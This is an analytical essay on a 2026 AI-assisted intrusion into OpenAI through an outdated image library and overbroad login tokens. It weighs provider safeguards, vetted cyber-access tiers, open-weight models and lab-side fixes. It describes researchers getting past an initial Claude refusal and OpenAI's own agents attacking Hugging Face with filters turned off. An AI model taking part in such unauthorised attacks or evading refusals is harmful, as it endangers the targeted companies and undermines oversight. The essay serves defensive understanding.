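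In a 1988 paper, the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a different problem, which he called the confused deputy. His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a protected folder, so it had permission to write there. The folder also held the company's billing records. A user who had no access to the folder told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. Similarly, at OpenAI, intruders without a GitHub login of their own got a change into GitHub by asking Codex, which had permission to make one.

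The two cases are only partly alike. Hardy's compiler used its own permission to serve someone who plainly lacked it, whereas Codex received a valid token and had no obvious way to tell the intruders from the employee. Hardy's remedy was to make each request carry its own permission, so that a program can't use every permission it has. OpenAI's tokens already worked a little like this, but they granted far too much permission, so Hardy's remedy would have helped only if OpenAI had also limited what they allowed.

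In the early 2000s, the economist Hal Varian studied how much effort people will put into a system whose reliability they share. In his models, this depends on whether reliability is determined by everyone's combined effort, the best effort, or the worst. The last two cases apply to OpenAI. One strong barrier is enough to block a single route, so security along that route depends on the best effort, and everyone else can relax. Security across all the services that share OpenAI's login depends on the worst effort, because an intruder can pick the weakest service.

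Where security depends on the single best effort, Varian expects the work to fall to whoever gains the most from it relative to its cost. Here that was OpenAI, which owned the code and could easily limit the tokens. His models fit the other parties less well because they assume that people know what they are sharing. Libheif's developers had no idea that their library was part of OpenAI's defences, so they weren't really leaving the work to OpenAI.

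The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes in all of them line up. He paid particular attention to weaknesses that can go unnoticed for years until something else goes wrong. The outdated library and the overpowered tokens were both weaknesses of this kind. Of the four accounts, his probably describes the intrusion best, but it can easily suggest that the holes line up by chance, whereas Hacktron's researchers were looking for a place where they lined up.

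### An illustrative calculation

A simple example shows why looking matters so much. The numbers are illustrative and don't estimate the risk at OpenAI or anywhere else.

Suppose an intruder needs four conditions to be true at once: an outdated library, no effective sandbox, a token with too many permissions, and an account with a useful connector. If each is true 10% of the time, independently of the others, the path is open with probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. A security team that examined this path would reasonably call it safe.

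A large company has many possible paths because its many services, libraries and account types can combine in many ways. If there are 5,000 independent paths, each with a 0.01% chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5000, or about 39%.

An open path does no harm until somebody finds it, so an attacker's success depends mainly on how many paths they have the resources to check.

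| Paths the attacker can check | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% |
| 500 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 39% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

An expert who needs a week to check each path would take about a year to check the first row and would almost certainly find nothing, so the defences would look excellent. If models cut the cost of checking a path to a hundredth, the same budget would reach the third row, even though the company's systems were no weaker.

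Finding exploitable flaws has become cheaper for at least one stage of an intrusion. In October 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel for flaws that let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. Hackaday reports that the run found 2,300 candidate bugs and produced 948 working exploits for about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,279 each. The hacking contest Pwn2Own has historically paid $20,000 for one exploit of this type. The comparison is rough, because a prize isn't the same as the cost of the work and outsiders can't use OpenAI's model. Defenders can also search for these flaws, and other contributors fixed more than 100 similar ones in the kernel during the run without OpenAI's help.

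Results like these change the likelihood of individual conditions as well as the number of paths. If so many kernel exploits exist, an intruder who needs one will have it far more than 10% of the time. If the likelihood of just one condition in the example rises from 10% to 50%, the chance that at least one of the 5,000 paths is open rises from 39% to about 92%.

### Why shared components matter

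The calculation assumes that the conditions are independent, but they often aren't. A company that is slow to install updates may well be careless about tokens too. If two of the four conditions always occur together, each path has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being open instead of 1 in 10,000, and the chance that at least one of the 5,000 is open rises above 99%.

Sharing a component can make it less likely that any path is open, but more paths tend to be open at once when that component is vulnerable. Suppose all 5,000 paths run through the same library, which has a 10% chance of being vulnerable on every path and is otherwise vulnerable on none. The other three conditions stay independent. The chance that at least one path is open falls from 39% to about 10%, but when the library is vulnerable, about five paths are open at the same time.

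That offers little reassurance once somebody has found a flaw in the library, because the first condition is then met on every path and the chance that at least one is open is above 99%. The attacker can also reuse much of the work of writing the exploit. And 10% is a low estimate for a library such as libheif, given how many open issues Debian has counted.

After they had finished with OpenAI, Hacktron's researchers spent weeks finding out how many other applications depended on the same image-processing software, libheif. *HEIF Heist* explains that companies rarely install libheif on purpose. It comes with other tools, such as ImageMagick or sharp, or with an operating system. An attacker can upload test pictures to learn roughly which version a service uses, then prepare a file for that version.

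The firm says it could run commands and leak files at Slack, and run commands in Meta's main products through an uploaded image. It also lists Next.js, where the attacker wouldn't have needed an account. Vercel, which makes Next.js, published that flaw on 25 August, according to Cornelißen, and stopped its software from processing the affected image format until a fix could spread. That is good independent confirmation that flaws in one library can reach many unrelated products.

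Some of Hacktron's other examples are weaker. *HEIF Heist* includes GitHub Enterprise, the version of GitHub that companies run on their own servers. But Hacktron's list of advisories describes the GitHub flaw as a timing problem between two simultaneous uploads and doesn't mention libheif. The attacker would also have needed permission to change a repository. The page mixes what the researchers did with what they think was possible. It says the flaws "could have allowed" a dump of OpenAI's private repositories, which the researchers didn't attempt.

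In *HEIF Heist*, Hacktron says that the newest models cut the work to between one and three days per target, slightly longer than the one or two days in its account of the OpenAI intrusion. Some attempts succeeded only after thousands of uploads, yet as far as the researchers know, only Shopify noticed.

Other companies may have noticed without telling Hacktron, or may have blocked the uploads automatically. Hacktron also doesn't say how many companies it probed, so nobody can work out a detection rate. But the claim is plausible, because ordinary users upload damaged pictures all the time, and an engineer who sees an image processor crash and restart will usually assume that one of those pictures caused it.

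## What the maker of the attacking model can prevent

The company that supplies an attacker's model can refuse to help the attacker. It can also often see much more of the attack than the victim can, because the attacker's instructions and the model's answers pass through the company's computers.

These powers matter most when an outsider directs the attack. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was running the models itself and had turned off the filters that apply to customers. It said it wanted to measure the models' maximum ability (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Stricter rules for customers couldn't have prevented that attack, though a better sandbox might have.

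### How a provider holds a model back

The developer builds some of the restraint into the model itself by training it to decline certain requests. The model has to assess each request from what the conversation contains, and its assessment is sometimes wrong.

Providers also run classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block those that look like part of an attack. Providers can adjust a classifier without retraining the model. Some blocks are partial and only move the user to a less capable model. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, says this happened to him when he asked Claude Fable 5 to edit his essay, because of the topic.

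Monitoring is slower. Software flags suspicious activity, a person reviews some of the flags, and the provider can close the account. By then the model may already have given a lot of help.

A provider can also choose who gets a model. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. By December it was offering later versions of Mythos through vetted access, including to individuals on ordinary paid plans.

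### Who gets fewer restrictions

In October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program replaced its single level of access with three tiers. OpenAI divides its programme, Daybreak, into Blue and Red. The table gives the rules as of late November and early December.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real |
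| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Exploit development and authorised attacks on systems |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Exploit development and authorised attacks, with fewer refusals on more models and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |

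OpenAI's newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires an approval on top of Red. Fernholz calls it ChatGPT Cyber in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*

Anthropic asks an individual for photo identification and a description of their security work, and aims to decide within two days. Decisions on Red Team Access are meant to take two weeks but have been taking longer because of demand. A security firm must support its application with evidence such as a testing accreditation or a recent CVE credit (a public acknowledgement that it found a flaw). Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications together with the US government. OpenAI also checks identities and requires individuals to log in with a physical security key.

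The key protects honest users' accounts, which attackers have reason to steal. Anthropic also makes Defense Access users replace their API keys, which let programs use Claude, at least every seven days, and plans to stop accepting API keys from them from 15 December. These measures make a stolen password or an old API key much less useful. They might not stop someone who steals a token after the owner has logged in, as Hacktron's researchers did at OpenAI.

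Approval doesn't remove every restriction. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described Daybreak Blue as access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber restrictions. By late November OpenAI had released several stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, but Blue users still had the standard safeguards on those, so they had to use an older model to get fewer refusals.

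### What the companies record

Anthropic requires data retention for its programme so that it can look for misuse, and by default, people review the automated flags. However, organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without Anthropic keeping their data. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

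Approval for Daybreak doesn't entitle a customer to zero data retention, which OpenAI handles separately. A customer that has zero data retention and wants GPT-6 Cyber must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing and send its requests from network addresses approved in advance. According to SecurityBrief UK, OpenAI monitors both Daybreak tiers.

These records can help an investigator work out afterwards what someone did with a model, but they can help stop an intrusion only if someone recognises it in them while it is happening.

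### Why intent is hard to judge

A tester and a thief may ask a model for the same working exploit. The difference is who owns the target and whether the owner agreed to the test, and a conversation rarely contains reliable evidence of either. A user can claim to own the target without proving it. Anthropic bars requests with "stated malicious intent" in every tier, but this rule doesn't cover users who hide their intent.

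Hacktron's researchers got past an initial refusal, and much of what they asked Claude to do involved systems they ran themselves, as legitimate security research often does.

Even if a model's developer knows which company a user is targeting, it may not know whether the test is allowed. Anthropic's programme covers independent bug bounty research that stays within the bounty's rules. OpenAI's bounty paid for a fault in its login but excluded tests of the forum where the researchers exploited it. To enforce its condition, Anthropic would have had to know OpenAI's rules in some detail and which of the two systems the user was about to test.

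The problem is worse because attackers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider receives a million security requests in a month and 100 of them come from attackers. A filter that catches 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else's will block 95 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. Real filters may do better or worse, but Axios reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models.

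Vetted access is sensible because a provider can use a looser filter for a group that probably contains few attackers. But vetting only establishes who someone is and what work they usually do, not what they will do later. A firm like Hacktron, which has a list of credited discoveries, could plausibly meet the evidence requirement for Red Team Access today. The checks might still discourage such a firm from misusing the model, since Anthropic would know whom to hold responsible. They do less to discourage a criminal who uses someone else's identity.

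### Whether providers watch for attacks on other labs

Nothing public suggests that Anthropic noticed the attack on OpenAI while it was happening. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, says an Anthropic spokesman declined to comment.

Anthropic probably had some record of it. The researchers had vetted access to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* shows that the access programme required data retention that month. Whether anyone looked at the record is unknown. OpenAI had records of its own agents' attack on Hugging Face for more than a week before anyone at OpenAI connected the records to the attack.

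Neither company's programme rules describe any screening for attacks on other AI developers. OpenAI's policy against cyber abuse would cover an unauthorised attack on anyone, including a competitor. Anthropic gives power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers as examples of targets that need its highest tier, and it could add AI labs to the list. A warning triggered by a rival's name or web address would also take little work to build and might catch careless attackers.

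Such a warning would miss people who practise on their own copies of the target and never name the real one. It would also flag researchers invited by the targeted lab's bug bounty. The targeted lab might not want the model's maker to study these conversations more closely, since some would contain working exploits for the targeted lab's systems. The maker already has that material if it retains the data, but screening would mean that its staff read more of it.

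### Why Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model

The same difficulty in judging intent hindered Hugging Face's investigation in July. The company first gave its logs to leading models through their makers' commercial services. It had to submit many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the makers' safeguards blocked the requests. In its notice, which Willison quotes, Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It didn't name the models, but Willison guesses they were Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

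Hugging Face then switched to GLM 5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). The logs contained stolen credentials, so running the model locally meant the investigators didn't have to send those credentials to another company.

The company, led by Clem Delangue, pointed out that this was unfair, because no usage policy had restrained its attacker while the providers' safeguards had blocked its own investigators. The company distributes open-weight models and so has a commercial interest in them, but its complaint is still strong. Willison thought the incident made the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is harming software security.

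The refusals probably did limited damage here. Hugging Face seems to have done most of the analysis after locking the agents out, and it finished within hours. It could do this only because a capable open-weight model existed. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors and undercut American competitors, but argues that a US ban on them would have stopped an American company from defending its own network.

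Hugging Face might have avoided the problem by getting vetted access beforehand. Anthropic was already running a free programme for security professionals in July. Schneier thinks Hugging Face was probably excluded from special access because of its French origins, but that is a guess, and the company may never have applied. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the grounds for refusing an organisation, which include doubts about its identity, the legal environment it operates in and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. French origins are not on the list, although a cautious reviewer could perhaps count them under the legal environment.

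Defense Access and Daybreak Blue now both cover incident response and malware analysis, which is closer to what Hugging Face needed. But even Anthropic's two-day target is slow for a company with intruders in its network, so a security team would have to apply before an attack.

### What defenders say they are losing

Max Justicz, chief technology officer of the startup Charge Robotics, looks for software flaws as a hobby. Fernholz reports that Justicz used GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue to find a severe flaw that could have let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu. Justicz had the model examine code in which he had found a flaw years earlier and asked for others at least as bad. The search took two hours. He reported the new flaw to Debian, which fixed it.

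Justicz says OpenAI has recently "nerfed" Daybreak Blue, making it less useful for finding vulnerabilities. He wonders what someone could find with more time and a less restricted model. OpenAI's decision to keep standard safeguards on its newest models for Blue users may explain part of his complaint, though he doesn't say which model he was using at the time.

His own experience is also a reason for caution. He joined the programme by uploading a photo of his driving licence, and spent about $5,000 finding several exploits. Someone with a stolen licence might have done the same. OpenAI has since required existing individual users to add a physical security key, which makes an account harder to steal but doesn't show that its owner is honest.

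Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini of Hacktron raise a different objection in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*. They say an outright refusal is at least clear, and worry more about hidden restrictions, where a model becomes worse at security work and the user can't tell why. A tester could then mistake a restriction for a clean result and report that software is safe. This is one reason they test open-weight models for their own products, although Hacktron sells security testing and so has an interest in keeping capable models available.

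### What the providers say they are buying

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says the company wants to give trusted defenders its models before attackers use AI on a large scale. On this view, restricting other users' access is useful only if the defenders use the delay to find and fix flaws.

There is some evidence that they do. In a project with the security firm Trail of Bits covering 65 open-source programs, OpenAI counts 1,885 possible flaws and 661 patches, 458 of which maintainers had accepted. That is encouraging, but most of the possible flaws had no accepted fix, and some may not be real flaws.

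Anthropic says it wants to give advanced cyber abilities to defenders as widely as it responsibly can, but must weigh the risk that someone will divert or repurpose them. Its early restriction of Mythos Preview may have helped the companies given access. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a social media post describing a study of 13 large US firms in Project Glasswing. After they got the model, these firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms, which couldn't use it. The gain was about 40% when the comparison was with 26 large firms outside China.

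The smaller figure is probably the better guide, because large Western firms resemble the 13 more closely. That comparison is still uncertain, since Anthropic chose the participants and might have picked firms already about to search harder for flaws. The study also counted disclosed flaws, which shows that firms found more of them but not that attackers found it harder to get in.

jyn, in *a year to fix security*, credits both companies' programmes with doing some good but argues that installing fixes is the hard part. Some critical systems need somebody to visit the machine, or a slow, staged update to avoid an interruption. The image library on OpenAI's forum is a more ordinary example. A fixed version had been available for about two months when the researchers got in, so another two months of restricted access to models wouldn't necessarily have helped.

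OpenAI could also spend more on the work. Fernholz contrasts the $1.2 million cost of OpenAI's Linux kernel search with the roughly $6 million it spent on a famous problem in fluid dynamics. OpenAI has separately announced a $1 billion initiative to support security professionals who work on critical infrastructure, a much larger commitment if the money reaches them quickly.

### How far open-weight models trail

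A provider's restrictions on its model can delay attackers only until they can get similar abilities elsewhere. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this delay at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding older closed models that performed about as well as new open ones. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM 5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. It did less well on a simulated corporate network, where an attacker had to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The network had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so the result is better evidence of what models can do against weakly defended systems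 than against well-defended ones.

A separate study by Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, estimated that open-weight models lag the best closed models by 5.7 months. It also found that the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could complete had doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, so open-weight models could probably complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

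AISI's estimate compared open-weight models with closed ones released by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought unusually large advances in April, and AISI warned that its figure was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would match them. Later tests give some evidence of how close open-weight models came.

| Tester and month | Test | Closed models | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
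| UK and US government institutes, July | ExploitBench score | 76.2% (average of leading US models) | 32.2% (Kimi K3) |
| The same institutes | Full exploits against V8 | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 (Kimi K3) |
| The same institutes | Steps in AISI's simulated network | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 (Kimi K3) |
| Z.ai, August | ExploitBench score | 78.0% (Mythos 5) | 54.4% (GLM 5.3) |
| Anthropic, September | Attempts that took control of a program | 6% (Mythos Preview) | 4% (GLM 5.3) |
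| Vals, November | Goals reached in simulated networks | 81% (GPT-6 Sol) | 73% (DeepSeek) |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the gap in the July results was widest in exploit writing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 never got full control in the V8 tests, but it completed AISI's whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts.

GLM 5.3 seems to have closed much of that gap. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, the model matched the leading US models at finding flaws but was well behind them at exploiting them. Anthropic, a competitor with little reason to flatter Z.ai, also found a large improvement. In Anthropic's test, quoted by Willison, GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded, while GLM 5.3 came close to Mythos Preview. GLM 5.3 was available for anyone to download less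 than five months after Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public.

Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, ran the tests that Wired reported in November. In one scenario, the model had to break into a company's network through its public website. In the other, which is closer to a cross-lab attack, it had to compromise one company to reach a second. Mediafax reports that GPT-6 Sol, used through Daybreak, reached 27 of the 31 goals in this harder scenario and DeepSeek's model reached 21. If both scenarios count equally in the overall averages, DeepSeek's model must have scored slightly higher in the easier one, with about 78% against 75% for GPT-6 Sol.

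The Vals result doesn't show that DeepSeek had nearly caught up with OpenAI's best model. *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, on the-geek.ru, calls GPT-6 Sol OpenAI's most advanced model for security work, but OpenAI reserves GPT-6 Cyber for a smaller group. The price difference may matter more. An attempt cost $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek, so an attacker could make several attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with GPT-6 Sol. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, points out that low prices also help companies test their own systems.

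It isn't clear how much criminals had gained from open-weight models. Axios' *China's new open source model accelerates AI hacking threat* quotes Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who had seen users of Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM 5.2 to help with hacking. He also said that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs found in real attacks weren't very good. He said this soon after GLM 5.2 came out in June, and GLM 5.3 is considerably better at writing exploits.

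Z.ai delayed the release of GLM 5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that selected security partners took part in the evaluation. Two weeks may be enough to find some flaws, but rarely enough for everyone to install the fixes. AISI notes that once weights are released, the developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and people can often remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

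If Anthropic had stopped Hacktron's researchers in July, the researchers would probably have struggled to find an open-weight model that could write the forum exploit, which even Opus 4.8 couldn't finish. But they could have tried GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on general sale, or written the exploit themselves, which Pedhapati estimated would take two or three months. By the end of August they could also have tried GLM 5.3 without Z.ai being able to tell.

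## What the attacked lab can change

If Anthropic had stopped Hacktron's researchers in July, the flaws in OpenAI's systems would still have been there for the next intruder to exploit, because only OpenAI and Discourse could fix them.

### The July repairs

OpenAI cancelled the affected sign-in tokens and sessions from the forum, which made stolen copies useless, including any that someone other than Hacktron had taken. An intruder who still controlled the forum could have collected new tokens as people signed in again. But OpenAI also narrowed the permissions of the forum's tokens, so a new one stolen from the forum should no longer open its owner's ChatGPT or Codex account.

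An intruder who takes over the forum could still read private messages there, or put up a fake login page to collect passwords. It's also unclear whether OpenAI has limited the tokens it gives to other services that use the same login. Its spokesperson mentioned only the forum's tokens in the statement CNA quotes, but OpenAI may have corrected the others without announcing it.

Discourse replaced the outdated libheif, which removed the flaw the exploit relied on, and put ImageMagick in a sandbox to limit the damage from future flaws. Ubuntu's *USN-8683-1* (2026), a notice from 26 August, covers several more libheif flaws, including one that might have let an attacker run commands. With a good sandbox, an attacker who used such a flaw would control only the picture converter and would need another flaw to reach the tokens. This makes an attack harder, but Hacktron says models helped it get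 past similar restrictions at other companies.

Repairs can also lose their effect as a system changes. After researchers published a serious ImageMagick flaw in 2016, a Discourse developer switched from ImageMagick to FastImage for inspecting uploads, as he explained on the company's support forum in *ImageMagick CVE-2016–3714*. Ten years later, FastImage couldn't read newer phone photos, so Discourse sent those to ImageMagick. Accepting that one file format brought back the old danger, even though nobody had reversed the 2016 repair.

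### Limiting what a login opens

Some measures close many more paths than others. In the earlier illustration, an intruder had 5,000 possible paths, each needing four weaknesses at once, and the chance that at least one was open was 39%. If the lab repairs a library that only 50 of those paths depend on, the chance stays at about 39%. If it cuts the likelihood that a token has too many permissions from 10% to 1%, the chance falls to about 5%, because every path needs such a token.

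A token can name the one service it is meant for. Codex would then reject a token issued to the forum, even one stolen seconds earlier. But every service has to check the name, and a service that skips the check works normally for honest users, so the omission may go unnoticed until an intruder finds it. Engineers also have to find every product that relies on the broader tokens, because narrowing the tokens will break some of them. That was evidently manageable for a help forum, but it could take much longer for a product built from many services that call one another.

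The company also has to repeat the check when it adds products. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman writes that the company now uses its models to search continuously for accounts with excessive privileges and unintended links between systems. This is probably the right response to a login that may have become dangerous only when OpenAI connected Codex to it.

Limits on staff connectors help no matter how the intruder got into the account. A lab can make a connector expire after a few hours, restrict it to the repositories a person is working on, and require a fresh approval before it can write anything. Hacktron's researchers used the employee's account early on a Saturday morning, San Francisco time. If the employee was in San Francisco and had needed to renew the connector with a security key each working day, it would probably have expired before the researchers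 tried to use it.

But they could have waited until Monday if nobody had cancelled the token by then. Short-lived connectors also interfere with agents that work overnight, and people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. Limiting a connector to one project is especially awkward at a company that keeps most of its code in a single repository.

### Approvals and separate accounts

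Requiring a second person to approve every change to core code would stop an attacker with one stolen account from altering a lab's products. The approval has to come from a different account and from someone the attacker can't instruct, so a review by the lab's own coding agent isn't a full substitute.

The main drawback of human approval is the time it takes. If agents propose 1,000 changes a day and a careful review takes ten minutes, the lab needs 167 hours of review a day, or about 21 full-time reviewers. Brockman recommends human review only for consequential changes, which takes less time, but an attacker will then try to make a malicious change look routine. Approval also doesn't stop a thief who only wants to read the repository. If the repository contains the lab's research methods, that theft may do more harm than a malicious change.

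Keeping staff accounts off public sites takes less work. If OpenAI's login had blocked company accounts from the forum, employees would have used separate accounts there, and Hacktron couldn't have reached the company's code even with the overly broad tokens. Relying on employees to remember this would be much weaker, because one person signing in with the wrong account would reopen the route. Customers' ChatGPT accounts would still have been exposed, so this measure can supplement narrow tokens but not replace them.

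### Finding hidden dependencies

A lab could ask its suppliers for a full list of the software in their products, including any that came with other components, because a company can't update a library it doesn't know it has. Discourse's own list of dependencies didn't include libheif, and OpenAI had even less reason to know about it, since the forum ran on another company's servers.

The list also has to show how many copies of each library there are. The image tool sharp comes with its own libheif, so updating the operating system's copy leaves the old one inside sharp. The advisory that Docker reproduces tells users to upgrade sharp itself to version 0.35.4.

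A complete inventory creates a lot of work, partly because the person who finds an outdated component often doesn't know whether they can safely replace it. In *Vulnerability patching of npm/gem dependencies in discourse*, a 2025 thread on Discourse's support forum, a user said their employer required fixes for every high or critical flaw before deployment. They asked whether updating the listed components blindly would break anything, and whether Discourse needed all of them. One reply suggested trying the updates to see what happened.

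Models can shorten the list of flaws by checking which ones matter. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026) describes a tool, Codex Security, that checks whether a program can reach the faulty code. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an internal security drive in which agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% on running software. OpenAI reports a false-positive rate of 0.81% after that test but doesn't explain how it measured this.

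### Installing fixes before anyone labels them

Security teams usually don't rush to install a fix until an advisory is published. A lab could instead have a model review every change to the libraries that process untrusted files, and install those that correct memory errors even if nobody has labeled them security fixes. Claude Opus 4.8 did something close to this for Hacktron when it found the fixes missing from Discourse's copy of libheif.

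The table compares how long exploits and fixes took.

| Work | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 writes an exploit for the researchers' Mac | Under 3 hours |
| Hacktron adapts its exploit to another company | Usually 1–2 days |
| OpenAI limits the forum's tokens | About 14 hours after the report |
| Discourse prepares its fix | 2 days after the report |
| Ubuntu updates libheif | 30 days after the CVE record |
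| Debian 13 updates libheif | 81 days after the CVE record |

The times start from different events, so they aren't strictly comparable, but 81 days would have roughly matched the two to three months that Pedhapati thinks the forum job takes without Claude. The same delay is much more dangerous when the attacker needs only a day. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) quotes security researcher Himanshu Anand's more extreme claim that AI can turn a fix into a working exploit in 30 minutes. That may be true of easy flaws, but Opus 5 took most of a night to get an exploit working on a copy of Discourse.

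Updating quickly has its own risks. In a July bug report, Rathi (2026) describes a libheif fix that added a size check containing an arithmetic error. An extremely large number could pass the check and cause the same unsafe memory access that the fix was meant to prevent. A company that installed this fix immediately would have been no worse off than before, but it would have believed the problem was gone. Other updates break working software. OpenAI withdrew 0.53% of the fixes from its security drive, so a company that installs thousands of fixes should expect some failures and test each fix on a few machines first.

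A fix also does nothing until it reaches the machines. OpenAI found that some fixes its engineers had accepted into the code weren't yet running everywhere. A team that counts accepted fixes can therefore overestimate how safe it is.

### Alarms on repeated crashes

An alarm can limit how much time an intruder has, but it doesn't close any path of attack. Hacktron's malformed images caused crashes that, as far as Hacktron knows, only Shopify noticed.

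A useful alarm would count decoder crashes per account as well as in total. Suppose a site handles a million pictures a day and one in 100,000 crashes the decoder by accident, which makes ten crashes a day, nearly always from different people. Someone working out an exploit on the live site might cause hundreds from a few accounts. Honest users would rarely set off an alarm that required five crashes from one account in an hour.

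An attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts or practise elsewhere. Hacktron's researchers practised on their own forums, so OpenAI's forum may have received few failed attempts. Discourse, which hosted one of the researchers' forums, was better placed to notice the failures.

Someone also has to investigate each alert and act on it. Brockman says models now examine almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person does, which could make it practical to investigate every crash. Anthropic's monitoring caught some activity when the startup Cathedral Systems broke in that autumn. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic noticed it before Cathedral's report and shut off access the same day. Cathedral's agents still reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages.

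### What a bug bounty should cover

Cathedral's people spent a few days trying and failing to break into Anthropic. Its agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in under 12 hours. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and said that connecting outside applications to company systems is an acute problem for the whole industry, according to Inc. Russia, relaying The Washington Post. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, outsiders got in through a supplier. This is a strong argument for bug bounties to cover suppliers' services, such as the forum, which OpenAI's programme had left out.

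A lab needs a supplier's agreement before testing the supplier's systems. It could write this into the contract, or pay the supplier to run a separate copy for testers. It could also give researchers a test account and a forum token, tell them to assume the forum has been compromised, and ask them what the token lets an attacker access. That would have exposed the fault in OpenAI's login without anyone touching Discourse's servers.

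A lab that widens the scope of its bounty program should expect some strangers to see private records and some of its business software to stop working for a while. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking its bounty rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the company's systems, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Anthropic switched off the affected services until their makers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws, according to Inc. Russia.

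OpenAI's $6,500 award looks small next to what the researchers could have taken. Hacktron's staff biography page, *チーム*, lists larger awards from other companies. Harsh Jaiswal earned $115,000 from Meta and $50,000 from Apple for finding ways to run commands on their servers. A Hacktron team also earned $170,000 from Vercel for bypassing its firewall's protection against a known flaw.

OpenAI raised its bug bounty awards in November. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) puts the new base award for a critical flaw in a core product at up to $30,000, or up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. OpenAI is also topping up awards it made in the 30 days before the announcement, but Hacktron had already been paid by 18 September, too early to qualify.

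An award for reporting a fault has to compete with other companies' awards for researchers' time. It doesn't have to match what a criminal would pay, because most researchers wouldn't sell to one. Compared with other companies' awards, $6,500 was low for a fault that exposed staff accounts and source code, although the break-in took only a few hours of human work.

Higher awards also attract more bad reports. The Hacker News reports that HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, paused one for open-source software in March because AI-assisted researchers were finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. Maintainers also had to read plausible reports of flaws that a model had invented. OpenAI now pays extra for reports that include a reliable demonstration, which should discourage invented ones. But a bonus for demonstrating a flaw's impact gives researchers a reason to go further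 into a system, as Hacktron did after its first report.

### The Hacktron partnership

OpenAI's November partnership with Hacktron addresses part of the scope problem by contract. In *Partnering with OpenAI*, Hacktron's chief executive, Zayne Zhang, says the firm's researchers will work with OpenAI's engineers and give priority to connections with third-party services. The partnership directs effort to the kind of weakness that let Hacktron in. Engineers who know how the login works can also point the researchers to places an outsider might never find.

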